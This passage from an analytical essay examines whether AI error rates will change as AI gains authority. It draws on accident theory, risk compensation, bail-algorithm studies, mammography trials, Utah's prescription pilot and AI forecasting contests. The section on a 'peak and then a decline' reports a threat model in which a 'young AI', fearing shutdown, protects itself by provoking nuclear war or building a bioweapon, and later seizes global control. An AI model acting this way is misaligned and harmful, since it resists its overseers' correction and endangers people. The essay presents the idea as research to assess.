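Giving an AI system more authority can increase both properties. Software that drafts payment instructions for a clerk is loosely coupled, since the clerk can stop and ask questions. If a company removes the clerk and lets the software deal directly with other firms' agents, errors can spread further before anyone notices them. Accidents could then be worse even if each agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk did.

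On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, one large automated selling program had set off a chain of reactions among other traders' programs. Prices steadied after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, which interrupted the programs' reactions to one another without making any of them more accurate.

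Perrow's theory predicts a minimum level of accidents that better components can't remove, and more accidents if people build more of the systems prone to them. It does not predict that the error rate will keep rising.

### The reply from high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers launch and land jets within minutes of each other on a crowded, moving deck, with fuel and weapons nearby. Air traffic controllers and the staff of a Californian nuclear plant also did complex, tightly coupled work. All three had far fewer serious accidents than the researchers would have expected.

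The researchers attributed this to habits that other organisations could learn. Crews rehearse constantly, and several people watch for the same mistake. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Managers reward people who report their own errors, which reveals small faults before they can combine.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the optimists, but he found a series of near-disasters, some of them caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots in nuclear-armed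 jets prepared to take off before an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

The Berkeley studies are good evidence that organisations can keep accidents rare, but it is less clear that companies using AI will resemble the organisations in those studies. Aircraft carrier crews spend years practising with equipment that changes slowly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so habits learned with one model may not suit the next. They also cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Unlike a navy, a company may also lose customers if it pays for extra staff or stops work to prevent an accident.

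### Competition to delegate

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, thinks competition will push firms and armies to hand over decisions to AI systems too early. He argues this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and, with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

Suppose every bank has staff check its software's loan decisions. Then one bank drops the check, answers customers in seconds and cuts its costs. The others lose business and drop their checks too, even those whose managers think it unwise. As experienced staff leave, the banks lose the ability to resume checking. Armies face stronger pressure to drop human checks, because an officer who stops to approve each shot may lose to an enemy whose weapons fire without approval.

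The invented profits in the table show why good intentions may not be enough. They are for one bank, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its reviewers | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps its reviewers | 10 | 4 |
| Bank removes them | 14 | 7 |

The bank earns more by removing its reviewers, whatever its rival does. Both banks therefore remove them and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. Now suppose that courts make a bank without reviewers pay for the harm its errors cause, at an average cost of 5. Removing the reviewers then earns a bank 9 instead of 14 if its rival keeps its own, and 2 instead of 7 if its rival removes them. Keeping them becomes the better choice in both cases. If the average cost were 2, both banks would still remove them.

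Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition can override caution even in a closely regulated industry, and the example they cite, Boeing's 737 MAX, supports their view. Boeing rushed out a fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus, and gave it software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The penalties can also be severe, since American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, though they did so only after the second crash.

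Competition raises error rates only where it leads firms to remove reviewers who were catching errors, or to give systems cases they cannot yet handle.

Liability is the most direct of several things that could weaken the pressure. Trout and colleagues counted 173 cases involving generative AI filed between 2023 and 2025. But insurance can reduce the effect of liability. Many existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may pay for losses it never priced, and a company with such a policy pays no extra premium for taking more risk. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves companies to bear more of the cost.

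Regulation could require all firms to keep the same safety checks, so that none could cut them to gain an advantage. Many current rules require reporting instead, which is a weaker measure. Mengesha and colleagues describe a duty in the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and a Californian law that covers only the most serious incidents at a few leading developers. Reports may help regulators write better rules later, but a duty to report does not require firms to keep a reviewer in place.

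Customers can also punish unreliable firms, and managers seem to know it. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. This is evidence against the simplest version of Hendrycks's argument, in which nobody can risk waiting. But customers leave only if they can see the errors. A traveller notices when an airline's chatbot books the wrong flight, but a loan applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. Armies have no customers, so their restraint depends on treaties and on commanders' fear of weapons that fail.

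### A peak and then a decline

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger start from Yampolskiy's forecast that failures will increase, but they expect a peak followed by a decline. They place the peak in both probability and seriousness between the first AI that can improve itself and the moment when one AI, or a group of them, gains power over the whole world.

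The danger in the middle period comes from what Turchin and Denkenberger call young AI, which is somewhat more capable than people but not yet superintelligent. It has to act quickly because its owners may switch it off and rival systems may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might protect itself with crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a simple biological weapon. A more advanced system might be able to take control without killing anyone.

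Competition makes this period worse. One guess is that about 100 teams are trying to build such a system and will succeed at evenly spaced times over two years. Successes would then come about seven days apart, which is too little time for careful testing. The first launch would provoke other teams to release systems that were not ready, and several powerful AIs might fight one another.

The seven-day figure depends heavily on the guess about the number of teams. With only three serious teams spread over the same two years, the gap would be about eight months. Turchin and Denkenberger also leave the relative probability of their scenarios to future research, so the peak is based on a judgement about which dangers seem most likely rather than on data.

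The decline in failures may not be good news. Failures become rarer in their account because an AI with global power would have no rivals left and would rarely break down. If it had harmful goals, it might pursue them without making any mistakes. They also warn that even if breakdowns became less likely, each would do more damage as the system became more advanced, because more would depend on it.

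A similar curve can occur without superintelligence. Errors rise when a technology spreads into new kinds of work, and fall as people learn what goes wrong. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists used pooled malpractice claims to develop safer practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. Such learning requires organisations to share their failures. Companies that use AI often have reason to hide theirs, and neither the European nor the Californian reporting rules require authorities to publish the reports they receive.

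## The case that error rates will stay roughly flat

Institutions choose which cases to give an AI system. If an institution hands over each kind of case once it expects the system's errors there to be tolerable, a better system gets harder cases and its error rate barely changes. For example, an insurer might first let software settle claims for cracked windscreens. When the software improves, the insurer adds collisions in which the drivers disagree about what happened, and the software makes about as many mistakes per claim as before.

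Nobody appears to have published an outright prediction that AI error rates will stay flat. The view is an inference from research on how drivers respond to safer cars, from economic models of competition between AI companies, and from an essay on why organisations are slow to trust AI with important work.

### How better systems end up with harder cases

A simple model shows how this could happen. An institution's cases run from the easiest, at rank q = 0, to the hardest, at q = 1. The system's chance of error on a case is k × q, so k is its error rate on the hardest case, and a better system has a lower k. The institution hands over every case on which the chance of error is below some tolerance, t.

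The expected error k × q is below t whenever q is below t/k, so the system gets a share t/k of the cases. Its error on them rises evenly from zero to t, so the average is t/2. This average doesn't depend on k, as long as some cases are still too hard to hand over. The table uses a tolerance of 2%.

| Error on the hardest case (k) | Share of cases handed over | System's average error | System's errors if a million cases arrive |
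|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 2,000 |
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 5,000 |
| 2% | 100% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.5% | 5,000 |

As k falls from 10% to 2%, the system becomes one-fifth as likely to make an error on any given case, but its average error rate stays at 1%. The number of errors rises fivefold because the system handles five times as many cases. Once k reaches 2%, no harder cases remain, so further improvement lowers both the error rate and the number of errors.

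Even if the system's error rate stays flat, the institution can make fewer errors as it gives the system more of the work. If people make errors on 3% of cases, whatever the difficulty, and the system makes errors on 1%, the institution's overall rate is 2.6% when the system handles a fifth of the cases and 2% when it handles half.

The tolerance also has to stay the same. If an institution whose system has a k of 4% raises its tolerance from 2% to 3%, it hands over 75% of its cases and the average error rises to 1.5%. Competitive pressure could lead institutions to raise their tolerance. A new law or a scandal could lower the tolerance, and the error rate with it.

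An institution can set its tolerance for errors by comparing savings with losses. If automating a decision saves $2 and an error costs $100, automation saves money as long as the chance of error is below 2%. If an error costs $10,000, the limit is 0.02%. Error rates could therefore stay flat in both claims handling and surgery, but at very different levels. This calculation leaves out harm to other people unless the institution has to pay for it.

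If the error rose as k × q² instead of in a straight line from easy to hard cases, the average would be t/3, which doesn't depend on k either. But the model does assume that each improvement reduces errors on all cases by the same proportion. If developers corrected mistakes only on the cases a system already handled, its error rate would fall and it would get no new cases.

### Drivers in safer cars

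The best-known precedent comes from road safety. In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and penetration-resistant windscreens. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features.

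The economist Sam Peltzman disagreed. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), he concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths because other effects, including changes in how people drove, had offset almost all of the benefit. His figures suggested that the devices saved some people inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents increased. We would expect this if drivers took more risks when they felt safer, a response economists call risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

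The psychologist Gerald Wilde turned the idea into a general theory in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on health and safety at work, this target depends on what people expect to gain or lose by behaving safely or unsafely. On this theory, a safer road has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it also changes how much risk people want to take. The target corresponds to the tolerance in the model above.

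How well the theory fits the facts depends partly on whether road deaths are counted per person or per mile driven. Wilde preferred to count them per person, and claimed that this rate showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987. But people drove far more by the end of that period, so deaths per mile, the usual measure of driving errors, fell steeply.

Other researchers also challenged Peltzman's result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but its effect appeared to be much smaller than the direct benefits of the safety devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985)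 re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no sign that drivers had offset the benefits.

This evidence supports partial compensation at most, so error rates would fall slowly rather than stay flat. Suppose k falls from 10% to 4%. If the institution handed over no new cases, the system's average error would drop from 1% to 0.4%. If it raised the system's share of the work from 20% to 35%, instead of 50%, the average would drop to 0.7%.

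But institutions may compensate more fully than drivers do. A driver with better brakes gains perhaps a few minutes by speeding, while a company that can automate another 30% of its cases may save a great deal of money. Managers also choose deliberately which cases to automate, after looking at the figures. Much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, as it fell on pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

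### Risk compensation in AI

Several writers have applied the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that better performance can lead operators to take more risks, as seat belts may have led drivers to do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that people might adjust their use of AI according to how safe it is. He expects more caution where failures would cost more, and notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

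The closest thing to a forecast of flat error rates is a result from a mathematical model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the result with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company about it. Several years later, the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before.

Robert Trager and four colleagues developed a model in which companies can build a more capable system if they accept more risk. In this model, a safety discovery reduces the risk from a system of any given capability. But it also lets a company build a more capable system with no more risk than before, and the company may do this to beat its rivals. The risk from the added capability can cancel the whole benefit of the discovery.

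The risk starts to fall once companies reach a "performance boundary", beyond which extra capability is too expensive. This boundary is like the point in the tolerance model at which no harder cases remain. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they are already at the boundary and cannot respond by taking more risk. A small safety improvement may do less good among cautious companies because it encourages them to take more risk.

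The model shows only that risk could stay flat. Modeling Cooperation says that risk compensation usually removes just part of a safety gain, but expects competition to make the effect stronger in AI. The model is also about the chance of a disaster, not the rate of everyday mistakes.

Even if the error rate stayed flat, errors could become more harmful. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures could delay an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. It compares them to the chalk that gives a rock climber a better grip. If she is bound to fall eventually, the chalk only means that she falls from higher up. The argument depends on the failure being unavoidable. If safety measures can prevent it altogether, they may be worth having.

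### Reliability as a brake on adoption

Error rates will stay flat only if institutions also refuse to hand over cases until a system is good enough to handle them. The best-known argument that they will is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. They expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with decisions that matter. A system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail those early tests.

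They think market forces will be the main check on poorly controlled AI, because it will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that regulation will cover what the market misses. In aviation, for example, regulators held AI to the existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. In the tolerance model, this leaves t unchanged.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They see safety as a major reason, since complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise. But old methods may also survive because they are cheap and staff are used to them.

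Narayanan and Kapoor also point to driverless cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise had its licence revoked and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes. Four companies are a small sample, and the outcome for the fourth, Tesla, was still undecided. But as Waymo has expanded, the gap between its injury crash rate and its human benchmark has stayed about the same, which is roughly what the tolerance model predicts.

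*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from the same year, stresses that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily change the error rate in hospitals or banks until someone there decides to use it differently. Neither essay predicts what the error rate will be after that. With slow adoption, the rate could fall if institutions wait longer than they need to.

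In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that reliability was the main concern people cited about deploying AI, and that an agent could for now have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run automatically. The talk also points to a condition the tolerance model depends on, which is that there are some tasks an agent does reliably. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, and a company could safely hand over those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, ranking the tasks won't help the company find any that are safe to hand over.

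The argument covers only civilian uses, since Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models technology races between countries. In its model, a country that is behind will sometimes hold back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. How much risk it accepts depends partly on how hostile the two countries are, so armies may have no fixed tolerance for risk that would keep their error rates flat.

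### When institutions do not know the error rate

The main objection to the flat forecast is that institutions often hand cases to AI systems without knowing how many errors to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example themselves. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

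The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the tests, the tool was therefore partly detecting that a doctor had already recognised the illness. That information could not help warn a doctor who had not yet noticed the illness.

Suppose a hospital in the tolerance model has a tolerance of 2% and believes that k is 4% when it is 10%. It hands over half its cases instead of a fifth. The average error on those cases is 2.5% instead of 1%, and the error on the hardest of them is 5%.

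If institutions always underestimated errors by the same factor, the error rate would be higher than they intended but still flat. It would rise if that factor grew, and this could easily happen as systems move from routine cases, which are plentiful and easy to check, to rare or disputed ones.

Staff can also hide problems without meaning to. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes a pattern that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker observed when organisations introduced advanced but opaque technology. New capabilities lead managers to expect more, and workers find ways around the technology's quirks to keep up. From a distance, everything seems to run smoothly until a situation arises that the workarounds can't handle. A manager who sees only the smooth results may conclude that the system is ready for harder cases. Allspaw applies the pattern to AI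 using imagined examples from software engineering, which show how it could happen but not how often it does.

Institutions can correct their mistakes. Narayanan said in his talk that many companies had rushed to automate work with agents and were discovering the costs, including legal liability when an agent deletes important data. If such companies take work back from their agents, error rates could rise above the tolerated level for a while and then return to it.

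But this works only if someone notices the errors and can trace them to the system. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where it is fairly easy to blame a crash on a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A flat error rate is more plausible for uses that resemble transport, because a company that gives a system too much authority will probably find out.

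## Whether AI is already more accurate than people in the same job

If AI already makes fewer errors than people on the same cases, giving it more of those cases should reduce errors even if the technology doesn't improve. If it makes more errors than people, handing over the work should reduce errors only if the technology improves. Older studies comparing formulas with experts mostly tested simple sums on tidy records, so they don't establish how today's systems compare with people.

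Newer studies of courts, medicine and forecasting have mixed results. The best forecasting bots are now about as accurate as a team of professional forecasters. Radiologists detect more breast cancers with AI than without it, though the trial that showed this did not test the AI alone. Two prominent studies of bail decisions disagree about whether algorithms do better than judges.

### Bail in New York

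An American judge deciding on bail has to predict how a defendant will behave if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction from records of arrests in New York City. They then simulated letting it decide in place of the judges. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to return to court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

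The gains are large, but the algorithm never released or jailed anyone, and the selective labels problem makes such simulations difficult. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 fail to return. An algorithm would also release 70, but it would jail 15 whom the judge released, including 8 of the 14 who failed to return, and release 15 whom the judge jailed.

Of the 55 people whom both would release, 6 failed to return. Nobody knows whether the other 15 people the algorithm would release would have returned, because the judge jailed them. If they behaved like the 55, one or two would fail to return, giving the algorithm about 8 failures to the judge's 14. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the records, such as something a defendant said in court. If all 15 failed to return, the algorithm would have 21 failures, more than the judge.

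Kleinberg and colleagues narrowed this uncertainty by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour was on record. They then let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge. This avoids guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released, as long as lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The headline figures still depend on estimates of that behaviour, because the algorithm would also release some people whom even lenient judges jailed.

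### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with the missing outcomes by running an experiment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing either demands cash bail or releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. For a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the defendant's age and criminal record to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

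A miss in this trial is a release followed by a new crime, and researchers can count those directly. A false alarm is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and no record shows which cases those were. Random assignment helps because it makes the two groups alike, apart from chance. Both should contain the same number of people who would have behaved well if released:

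false alarms + correct releases = people who would have behaved well

The total on the right-hand side is unknown but equal in the two groups, so if the judge makes more correct releases in one group, the judge must make that many fewer false alarms in it. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge correctly releases 560 people without the scores and 580 with them. The judge then makes 20 fewer false alarms with the scores, whatever the total. If misses also rise from 180 to 185, the judge makes 15 fewer errors overall. The method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw their scores, since knowing might change how they behave.

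Across 1,891 cases, the scores made no significant difference to the judge's misses, false alarms or overall error rate, though the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it. The counts come from a 2024 draft of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge did not see the scores | Judge saw the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, formula recommended release | 510 | 543 |
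| Judge released, formula recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set bail, formula recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge set bail, formula recommended bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the formula had decided alone, although it never did. Where the judge and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements matter. In the group without scores, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended bail. Records of how those people behaved show how often the formula would have been wrong about them. The judge set bail for another 89 people for whom the formula recommended release, so nobody saw how they would have behaved without bail. For such cases, the researchers calculated a range covering every possibility and used the group with scores to narrow it.

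Even with this uncertainty, the formula clearly produced more false alarms than the judge. Its misses were not significantly different. The verdict depends on how bad each kind of error is:

weighted errors = misses + w × false alarms

Here w is the harm of an unnecessary bail demand divided by the harm of a release that leads to a new crime. The judge did clearly better when w was 1.78 or more. Below that, the data did not show which was better, and the formula did not do clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100. The 2024 draft also covered missed court dates and violent crime. For both, the formula made significantly more errors than the judge, even when the two kinds of error counted equally.

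Ben-Michael and colleagues then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too chose bail when it was unnecessary more often than the judge did, with no significant difference in misses. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best current models. It was also given only the inputs to the risk scores, while the judge could see the defendant in court. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a modern system that reads the whole case file would perform.

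The data also cover only the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their findings as an illustration of the method.

### Why the bail studies can disagree

Part of the explanation is probably where officials set the formula's cut-off. In New York, the simulated algorithm could jail only as many people as the judges did, so it could do better only by choosing more accurately whom to jail. In Wisconsin, the formula recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. About a quarter of the defendants committed a new crime, so even a perfect forecaster required to demand bail from 36% of them would do so unnecessarily in about 11% of cases.

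A formula can therefore be good at ranking defendants by risk and still make many errors because its cut-off is too strict. The Wisconsin formula takes account of a county's resources and tolerance for risk, so its cut-off is partly a policy decision. A looser cut-off might have made the formula look much better, but the trial doesn't show whether the formula would then have been more accurate than the judge.

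The tools also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a machine-learning model to many local cases, whereas the Wisconsin scores come from a short checklist. The judges' errors may also have differed. Replacing many New York judges with one algorithm removes the inconsistency between them, which could be a large part of the algorithm's advantage.

Giving a judge better predictions is also different from letting the algorithm decide. Even when the Wisconsin judge saw the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about a quarter of cases. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show the judge the scores only for defendants with high scores on several risks. Following it would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

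The New York simulation is still good evidence that an algorithm can rank defendants by one measurable risk better than judges do. The Wisconsin trial suggests that the tools courts already use may not have this advantage.

### Reading mammograms

The evidence is stronger in medicine, at least for AI that works alongside doctors. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI support raised the share of cancers that radiologists detected from 73.8% to 80.5% without adding false alarms.

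Gommers and colleagues mainly measured how many cancers were found between screenings, after a woman had been told her scan was clear. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This is a 12% reduction, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was no more than 20% worse than standard reading. AI met that standard, but the trial did not show that it was better. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were already large or advanced (38 compared with 48).

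The improvement in detection is hard to interpret. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening in the AI group and 260 in the standard group, a difference of about 80. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore not have been diagnosed within the next two years if screening had missed them.

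Some of these were probably slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have caught. Finding them early is useful, and it means that standard reading missed more cancers than its 26.2% miss rate suggests. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Many doctors suspect that some cancers still confined to where they began are harmless, so it is somewhat reassuring that the detection rate rose only for invasive cancers.

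The time savings are clearer. According to the medical news site ecancer, an earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports letting AI replace the second reader on many scans, which is a fairly small increase in authority. It can't show how many cancers the software would have missed alone, or how often a radiologist rightly ignored an area that the software had marked as suspicious. It also can't show whether radiologists would lose some of their skill after years of working this way.

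### Renewing prescriptions

Utah plans to let AI make some medical decisions by itself. In a pilot with the health technology company Doctronic, software interviews patients online and renews prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed professional has written. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. The software is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

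The state is increasing the software's authority in three stages, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of decisions each month. Becker's reports that the first stage covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, rather than 250 patients.

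TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives results from the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing the software's recommendations. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Converted to 1,000 requests, the figures look like this:

| What the software did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
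|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Needed more information first | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Passing it on was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The software was too cautious | 87 |

Without the review, the 65 patients would have received their renewals even though a doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They made up 9% of the software's renewals. That is a much higher rate of disagreement than Doctronic had reported to Utah's regulators. In its own review of 500 urgent care cases, the software's treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. The pilot is the better guide to how the software handles renewals, because the urgent care review tested a different task.

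These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. When a doctor asks for another test, only the patient's later health could show whether it was needed. There is no human baseline either. If two doctors reviewing the same requests would also disagree 9% of the time, the software is doing as well as a doctor. And the doctors relied on information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about.

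After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its software and the doctors disagreed as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". But a licensed professional had authorized every prescription, so the safety record reflects the work of both the software and its reviewers. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

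The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who renew without a proper assessment could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The five-month figures can't rule this out, because each renewal may look reasonable to everyone who reviews it while the patient slowly does worse than they would have on another drug. Nothing published from the pilot comes close to supporting the claim by one of Doctronic's founders that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

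### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests make the comparison easier, because forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. The bots are programs built around language models. They search for news about a question and then estimate the probability of each outcome.

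According to Metaculus, the professionals and the bots in the spring 2026 contest answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as petrol prices, elections and whether a company would file to sell shares. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. The organizers chose the ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

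The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the professionals give it 60%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

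| Season | Bots' average score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significantly different from zero |

A score of −20 means roughly that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots gave it 57%. At −0.26 the difference is too small to notice. The bots fell further behind until the middle of 2025 and then closed nearly the whole gap by spring 2026, as Wilson (2026) reported that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Extrapolating from the first four seasons would not have predicted this recovery.

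Better models are one likely reason, and better use of them seems to be another. In mid-2025 a bot that ran one fixed prompt came second out of 96. By spring 2026 more elaborate programs had overtaken bots of this kind, the best of which came 18th out of 173.

The bots that tied with the professionals were a carefully selected team. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so a company that bought a bot at random could do much worse than one that checked the bot's record first. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

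But the human baseline is very high, because Metaculus chooses its professionals for their excellent forecasting records. A bot that matches them is probably more accurate than nearly everyone whose job includes some forecasting. The radiologists and judges in the other studies were doing their ordinary work and hadn't been selected for unusual skill.

Other contests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, on a separate set of questions. In September 2026, AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with a company whose AI has done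 well in such cups, but he gives them less weight. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he compares them to exhibition matches.

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. In half an hour it can complete work that would take him a week. One bot read Amharic election results from Ethiopia to answer a question. People often have to rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

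Developers can also let a bot practise repeatedly on the same past event, such as an election, which human forecasters can't do because they remember the outcome. The developers give the bot only the information available before the event, ask for a forecast and compare it with what happened. Then they change the instructions and ask the same question again, and the bot has no memory of its first attempt.

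AI's results are weaker for questions about the effects of a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a cut in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

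As with bail decisions, some of the outcomes needed to answer these questions can't be observed. If a city cuts its police budget, nobody can observe how much crime there would have been under the old one. A bot can practise on thousands of elections with known winners, but it has few reliable answers to learn from about what would have happened under policies that weren't adopted. This matters for authority because a system that chooses between two policies has to predict the effects of both.

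### Which jobs suit machines

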